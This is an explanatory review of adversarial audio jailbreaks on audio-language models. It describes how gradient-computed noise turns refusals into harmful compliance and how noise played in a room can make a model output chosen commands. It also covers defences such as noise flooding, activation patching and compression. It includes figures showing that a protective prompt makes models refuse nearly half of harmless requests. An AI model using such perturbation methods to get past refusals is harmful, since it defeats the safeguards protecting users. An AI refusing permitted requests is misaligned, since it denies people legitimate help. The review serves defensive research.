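Random alterations sometimes get past a model's refusals, but an attacker has to try many of them and cannot predict which will work. An attacker with access to a model's internals can instead compute noise for a particular recording. In published tests, such noise turned most refusals into harmful replies, though it was far too quiet to hide any words. Adding a little random noise usually stops the computed noise from working.

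### How gradients aim a perturbation

An audio-language model assigns a probability to every possible reply to a recording. If x is the recording, δ the perturbation and y the reply an attacker wants, the attacker's loss is:

loss = −log P(y | x + δ)

The loss is low when the model is likely to give the reply the attacker wants. The attacker uses the gradient of the loss to adjust δ, making that reply more likely while keeping δ small. As in the linear example, such coordinated changes can be far quieter than random noise with the same effect. Attackers have less room to do this with written requests, which can change only by whole tokens.

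How realistic an attack is depends on what the attacker knows. Computing a gradient requires a model's weights, which the developers of open models publish and most commercial developers keep secret. Someone attacking a commercial service can compute noise on an open model and hope it transfers, meaning it also works on the service. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about a defence and computes noise meant to survive it.

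People who want harmful answers for themselves can send the assistant an altered audio file directly, but an attacker who wants to affect someone else's assistant has to play the noise aloud. The noise must then still work after passing through a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone.

### SpeechGuard's labels for safety and relevance

In *SpeechGuard*, Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024) tested random noise, computed noise and noise as a defence on the same models. They built four audio-language models at Amazon, two with the language model Flan-T5 and two with Mistral 7B, and also tested a public model, SpeechGPT.

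The researchers started with 390 harmful questions and kept the 180 that two leading language models both declined to answer. Fifteen people read these aloud, and the researchers used two sampling rates, which gave 360 recordings of the 180 questions.

A judge model, Claude 2.1, labelled each reply for safety and, separately, for relevance. When a speaker asked about methods to launder money, one model explained how lending money works. The judge labelled this reply "safe" and "irrelevant", so the mishearing wasn't counted as a refusal. Refusals count as relevant because they show that the model recognised the request, while replies that change the subject count as irrelevant even if the model understood the question.

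SpeechGPT's results show why both the safety and relevance labels are needed. The share of its replies that were both safe and relevant fell from 53.3% for typed questions to 43.9% for spoken ones. With the safety label alone, it would have looked safer with speech, because the share of safe replies rose from 53.3% to 61.3%. The share of relevant replies fell from 97.8% to 73.9%.

An attack succeeded only if it produced harmful compliance, meaning a reply that was both unsafe and relevant. The researchers attacked only recordings that had received a safe reply without noise. For SpeechGPT there were 158 of these out of 360 (43.9%), so evidently their safe replies were also relevant. The model had therefore apparently understood each request in clean audio, so mishearing is unlikely to explain a harmful and relevant answer in noise.

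### Random and computed noise on the same models

The table shows the share of these recordings that led to harmful compliance. For computed noise, it also gives the average ratio of speech to noise.

| Model | Random noise, 30 dB | Random noise, 60 dB | Computed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 0.6% | 0.3% | 93.4% (62 dB) |
| Flan-T5, trained on transcription first | 1.7% | 2.8% | 95.2% (64 dB) |
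| Mistral, trained on transcription first | 3.4% | 2.7% | 96.6% (68 dB) |
| The same, with extra safety training on text | 7.3% | 5.0% | 97.0% (68 dB) |
| SpeechGPT | 20.3% | 22.2% | not tested |

For random noise, a recording counted as harmful compliance if any of three noise draws produced it, which inflates the figures. If every recording had the same chance of harmful compliance on each draw, SpeechGPT's 22.2% would correspond to 8.0% per draw.

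The noise may not have caused all of SpeechGPT's failures to refuse. Noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 60 dB has a thousandth of the power of noise at 30 dB, yet SpeechGPT stopped refusing about as many requests with it. Peri and colleagues don't report repeated attempts with the clean recordings, so some of the failures could come from randomness in how the model chooses words.

Computed noise was far more effective than random noise, although it was much quieter. At 62 to 68 dB, it had about 1,600 to 6,300 times less energy than the random noise at 30 dB.

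Besides using gradients, the computed-noise attack had more than three chances to succeed, because its software checked the model's replies as it adjusted the noise and stopped at the first harmful one. This matters little for the first Flan-T5 model. Random noise broke 0.6% of its refusals over three draws, or about 0.2% per draw, and at that rate even 100 draws would break only 18%. For the Mistral model with extra safety training, random noise broke 7.3% over three draws, or about 2.5% per draw, and 100 draws could break 92% if all the recordings were equally vulnerable. They probably aren't, since Hughes and colleagues found large differences between requests, but some of computed noise's 97.0% success rate on that model may come from repeated tries.

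### Adding noise to stop computed noise

Peri and colleagues also tried a defence called noise flooding, which adds white noise to every recording before the model processes it. Computed noise depends on a precise pattern of sample values, and random noise disturbs that pattern. The model can still understand the speech because its audio encoder can tolerate some random noise. The method is a simplified form of randomised smoothing, in which a model processes many noisy copies of an input and the most common result is used.

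White noise at 60 dB, only slightly more powerful than the computed noise, reduced the attack's success rate from more than 90% to between 2.9% and 8.1%. At 30 dB the rate was at most 2.2%. Speech is easy to understand at these noise levels, so most of the models probably went back to refusing, although the paper doesn't report refusals separately.

Because the defence adds different noise each time, an attacker can replay the same file and may succeed on a later attempt. If every recording had an 8.1% chance of success on each attempt, 57% of recordings would succeed at least once in ten attempts. With a 2.2% chance, the figure would be 20%.

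The defence also affects answers to harmless questions. When Peri and colleagues tested three of their models on 100 such questions, noise lowered the share of helpful replies in all six comparisons, by 7 to 12 percentage points, though they describe the effect as not significant. For the Mistral model with extra safety training, the share fell from 81% to 73% at 60 dB and 69% at 30 dB. With only 100 questions, chance could explain most of these drops individually, but it is a less convincing explanation for all six. Noise at 60 dB also reduced helpfulness almost as much as noise a thousand times more powerful, so masked words are unlikely to be the whole reason.

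An adaptive attack largely defeated the defence when researchers tested it on the Flan-T5 model with transcription training, using white noise at 24 dB as the defence. The attack succeeded for 68.2% of the recordings, compared with 90.9% without the defence. But it needed computed noise with 100,000 times as much energy (an average of 10 dB instead of 60 dB), which a listener would notice. The researchers limited the attack's search time and acknowledge that a longer search might succeed more often.

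### SPIRIT and activation patching

Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRIT*, attacked two public models, Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni, using 246 harmful requests in three synthetic voices. Neither model complied with any request when the speech was clean or had random noise added. With computed noise, the attack's average success rate was 79% on Qwen2-Audio and 92% on LLaMA-Omni.

These attacks counted as successful if the model gave an affirmative reply, a looser standard than SpeechGuard's. When asked to write a book promoting illegal drugs, Qwen2-Audio agreed and then summarised *The Great Gatsby*. Some other replies answered the request but ended with a refusal.

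Mishearing is also harder to rule out here. The researchers transcribed the attacked recordings with Whisper large-v3, and the word error rate was between 6.0% and 16.7%, depending on the subject. With random noise that was loud but left the speech clear, the rate was between 0.3% and 4.0%. The computed noise affected sensitive words most, and in one transcript "bomb" became "van". Qwen2-Audio's encoder comes from the same version of Whisper, so the model may also have misheard some of these words. Many of the published replies still address the harmful request, so mishearing cannot explain every successful attack.

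To build a defence, Djanibekov and colleagues looked for the neurons that computed noise affects most. They compared each neuron's activations for the clean and attacked versions of a recording:

sensitivity = average over time of |activation with computed noise − activation without it|

Their most effective defence, activation patching, replaces the activations of the most sensitive neurons with those from a clean version of the recording. A real system would not have a clean version, so the researchers propose using a noise-removal program to approximate one. This takes about three times as much computation as an ordinary reply, not counting the noise removal.

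The table shows results for Qwen2-Audio. A higher share of failed attacks means a better defence. Usefulness is a judge model's rating, from 1 to 10, of answers to harmless questions about speech, music and other sounds. The last column gives Qwen2-Audio's word error rate on the easier and harder audiobooks.

| Defence | Failed attacks | Usefulness | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 6.77 | 2.64% / 5.25% |
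| White noise, quietest level | 97.6% | 5.96 | 7.25% / 21.30% |
| White noise, loudest level | 95.9% | 5.25 | 27.88% / 58.10% |
| Noise removal | 99.2% | 6.28 | 3.40% / 6.80% |
| Patching 10% of neurons in the audio encoder | 99.9% | 6.41 | 2.86% / 6.27% |
| Patching 5% of neurons in the language model | 96.3% | 6.80 | 3.15% / 5.89% |
| Patching 20% of neurons in the language model | 99.1% | 6.83 | 3.66% / 6.69% |

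Patching the language model appears to stop nearly every attack without making the model less useful, but the researchers tested these two effects with different replacement activations. They took the activations from the real clean recording when testing attacks, and from the output of the noise-removal program when measuring usefulness and word error rate. The model already refuses the clean recording, so activations from it should help restore refusal, and a real system may stop fewer attacks than the researchers measured.

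The test for failed attacks can also overstate the defence's success, because it searches replies for set phrases and can count broken text as a failed attack. Another method, adding a constant to the sensitive activations in the audio encoder, stopped 100% of attacks by this measure but raised the word error rate to 86% even on the easier audiobooks. The researchers don't report an attack that adapts to patching, so it is not known whether patching would withstand one better than noise flooding did.

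### Whether protective noise makes a model less useful

Djanibekov and colleagues conclude that white noise makes a model less useful, whereas Peri and colleagues describe the effect as not significant. They disagree partly because they used different noise levels. Djanibekov's quietest noise had an amplitude of about 2% of full scale. For speech at −20 dBFS, this would give a signal-to-noise ratio of roughly 14 to 19 dB, depending on the distribution they drew the noise from. Even the loudest noise in SpeechGuard's defence was quieter, at 24 dB, and far quieter noise, at 60 dB, already stopped most attacks.

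The results conflict less than the conclusions. In SpeechGuard, helpfulness also fell whenever the researchers added noise. Djanibekov's transcription results show that louder noise directly harms comprehension. To learn whether a defender can stop these attacks without making the model much less useful, researchers could run SpeechGuard's quieter noise on Qwen2-Audio and score refusals and misheard requests separately.

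### Why computed noise often fails to transfer

Peri and colleagues tried adding noise computed for one model to recordings for another. Among their own models, this succeeded about 10% of the time on average, even though the models had similar designs and training. On SpeechGPT, noise computed on the two Flan-T5 models succeeded for 6.3% and 10.4% of the recordings, compared with 20.3% and 22.2% for random noise, but random noise was allowed three attempts. A single random draw succeeded about 7% to 8% of the time, so the computed noise had apparently lost most of its advantage when transferred.

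Noise computed for one recording also worked poorly on others. The researchers tried ten perturbations on each new recording, and at least one worked on 5.1% to 8.2% of the recordings. The rate for the Mistral model with extra safety training was 7.9%, or about 0.8% per attempt, which is less than the 2.5% for random noise.

In *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked at which parts of a perturbation matter. On Qwen2-Audio, computed noise raised the success rate of 520 harmful requests from 0.8% to 76.7%, according to a judge model. After checking a sample by hand, the researchers estimate that the true rate with noise was about 87%.

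They then divided the perturbation into eight frequency bands and removed one band at a time, leaving the speech unchanged. Removing the highest band reduced the success rate to 5.4%. When they instead chose bands with equal shares of the perturbation's energy, removing any one of them reduced the success rate to between 7% and 16%. Making the whole perturbation slightly quieter had almost no effect. The attack therefore seems to depend on a pattern spread across many frequencies, which would help explain why a little random noise can disrupt it.

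A frequency filter would be a less effective defence than these figures suggest. It would also remove part of the speech, and an attacker could compute noise that avoids the frequencies it removes. In a small test with 20 requests, Chen and colleagues recomputed the noise using only a random half of the spectrogram, and the attack's success rate averaged 86%.

Even small differences between runs may affect whether the attack succeeds. With two other limits on loudness, it succeeded for 84% and 76% of 50 requests while the software was computing the noise. When the researchers later gave the finished recordings to the model again, the rates fell to 32% and 40%, and the researchers have not found the cause.

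Chen and colleagues found that attacks didn't transfer between Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni in either direction, although both models have encoders from the Whisper family. LLaMA-Omni isn't an ideal model for this test, because the judge counted 41% of its replies to clean harmful requests as successful attacks. Djanibekov and colleagues reported 0% for the same model with different requests and a different way of judging. This 41-point difference is larger than many published noise effects.

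### Noise played in a room

*Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks on other people's assistants, such as playing a sound in a public place to trigger a command on a stranger's phone or make it mishear its owner. The researchers computed noise using the weights of Qwen2-Audio.

In one experiment, the attacker tried to make the model produce a particular phrase from a recording that contained only noise. The phrases included a greeting that could wake an assistant and commands to delete calendar events or send money. When the researchers gave the model the audio files directly, it produced the chosen phrase every time.

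They then played noise through a laptop's speaker, recorded it on a phone and gave the recording to the model. The noise produced the phrase in all ten attempts when it was computed to allow for the distortions of speakers and microphones, and never when it wasn't. The ten attempts varied the randomness in the model's output, not the room. The researchers used one laptop and one phone, and the result could change with other devices, distances or echoes.

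Qwen2-Audio wrote commands but could not carry them out, because it had no access to a calendar or a bank account. The test also did not include a separate wake-word detector or a password check. The result shows that noise can control a model's output, but it does not measure refusal, because the speaker made no harmful request.

In another experiment, Sadasivan and colleagues measured how computed noise affects the model's transcription of people speaking to it. They used 100 clips of speech to compute noise that moves the audio encoder's output as far as possible from its output for clean speech, then tested the noise on 2,000 clips. They counted each difference from the model's own transcripts of the clean clips as an error. At the louder of two noise levels, the average error rate was 55% for computed noise and 21% for random noise of similar strength. At the quieter level, the rates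 were 28% and 21%.

In the room, the researchers generated four transcripts of each of 25 speech clips. They report perplexity, which is close to 1 when a model assigns a high probability to each token of its output and rises as the output becomes less probable. It averaged about 1 for clean speech, 3 with random noise and 14 with computed noise. In one example, "Peter, crouching in the front seat, saw nothing" became "Peter, look at the front of this dino." Someone who asked a question over this noise could get an irrelevant answer, or be refused something they hadn't asked for.

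Both kinds of noise still worked when the researchers changed the model's standing instructions and told it to ignore background noise. They didn't test whether the noise transferred to other models. An attacker in a café would therefore need to know which model people's devices used, or find noise that works on several models.

*Muting Whisper* (2024) describes a similar attack on transcription, in which a short computed sound makes Whisper transcribe none of the speech that follows. The language model in a cascade would then receive no request to answer or refuse. Feng and colleagues describe later work that builds on such sounds to change or suppress the output of audio-language models.

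### Compression and other defences

Sadasivan and colleagues tried three ways of processing the noise before it reached the model. The table shows how often the noise still produced the wake phrase.

| Processing | Original file | Recorded in the room |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Sample rate 20% lower or higher | 100% | 0% |
| Noise removal at full strength | 70% | 0% |
| Noise removal at three-quarter strength or less | 100% | 100% |
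| EnCodec compression, 1.5 to 12 kilobits per second | 0% | 0% |
| EnCodec compression, 24 kilobits per second | 50% | 0% |

EnCodec, a neural network that compresses audio and then reconstructs it, worked best as a defence, probably because it keeps the information needed to reproduce the sound and loses the fine details the attack depends on. A slight change in sample rate was enough to stop the recorded version of the attack, because playback had already weakened the noise.

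Noise removal was less effective here than in SPIRIT, where a program by the same developer stopped 99.2% of attacks, possibly because Sadasivan and colleagues, unlike Djanibekov and colleagues, had prepared their noise to withstand distortion. Sadasivan and colleagues expect that attackers could adapt to compression too. They did not test how compression affects the model's understanding of ordinary requests.

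The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists further defences for speech recognisers. One is to transcribe part of a recording separately and check whether it matches the same part of the full transcript. Another is to run the recording through several recognisers and compare their transcripts. This should work well when computed noise does not transfer, because only the recogniser under attack would output the attacker's words. But recognisers also disagree in natural noise, so a strict check could reject harmless requests from noisy places. A third defence, AudioPure, reconstructs the audio with a diffusion model, a neural network that can remove noise step by step.

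Another defence, *SARSteer* (2025), changes a model's activations to make refusal more likely. Its tests include both Gaussian and computed noise.

### What defences cost in refusals of harmless requests

Feng and colleagues measured how often two defences made models refuse harmless requests. The defences were VoiceShield, a classifier that screens recordings before they reach the model, and a protective instruction in the model's prompt. The researchers tested ten open audio-language models on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in synthetic speech.

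The table gives average attack success rates per request and refusal rates for harmless requests. The signal alterations included noise, echoes, compression and changes in speed and pitch. The voice changes included accent, emotion and language. Each of these attacks counted as successful if at least one of 20 attempts succeeded.

| Defence | No attack | Signal alterations | Voice changes | Harmless requests refused |
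|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 22.3% | 45.8% | 17.1% |
| VoiceShield | 4.4% | 18.9% | 44.1% | 30.7% |
| Protective instruction | 0.3% | 2.2% | 9.8% | 46.1% |

VoiceShield did little against altered audio and nearly doubled how often harmless requests were refused. The protective instruction stopped most of the attacks, but with it the models refused almost half of the harmless requests.

Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 requests, of which 10 are attacks that alter the signal and 990 are harmless. At the rates in the table, the protective instruction would prevent about two harmful replies and cause about 287 extra refusals of harmless requests. There would probably be fewer extra refusals in practice, because people ask about everyday topics such as the weather more often than about anything that resembles a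 safety test. A harmful reply may also do far more damage than an unnecessary refusal.

Feng and colleagues did not test computed noise or noise flooding, so these figures cannot show which defence would work best against computed noise. Noise flooding may cause fewer refusals of harmless requests than the protective instruction did, because it does not tell the model to be cautious. The drop of 7 to 12 points in helpfulness in SpeechGuard is not directly comparable, because an unhelpful reply can be a refusal, a mishearing or a poor answer.
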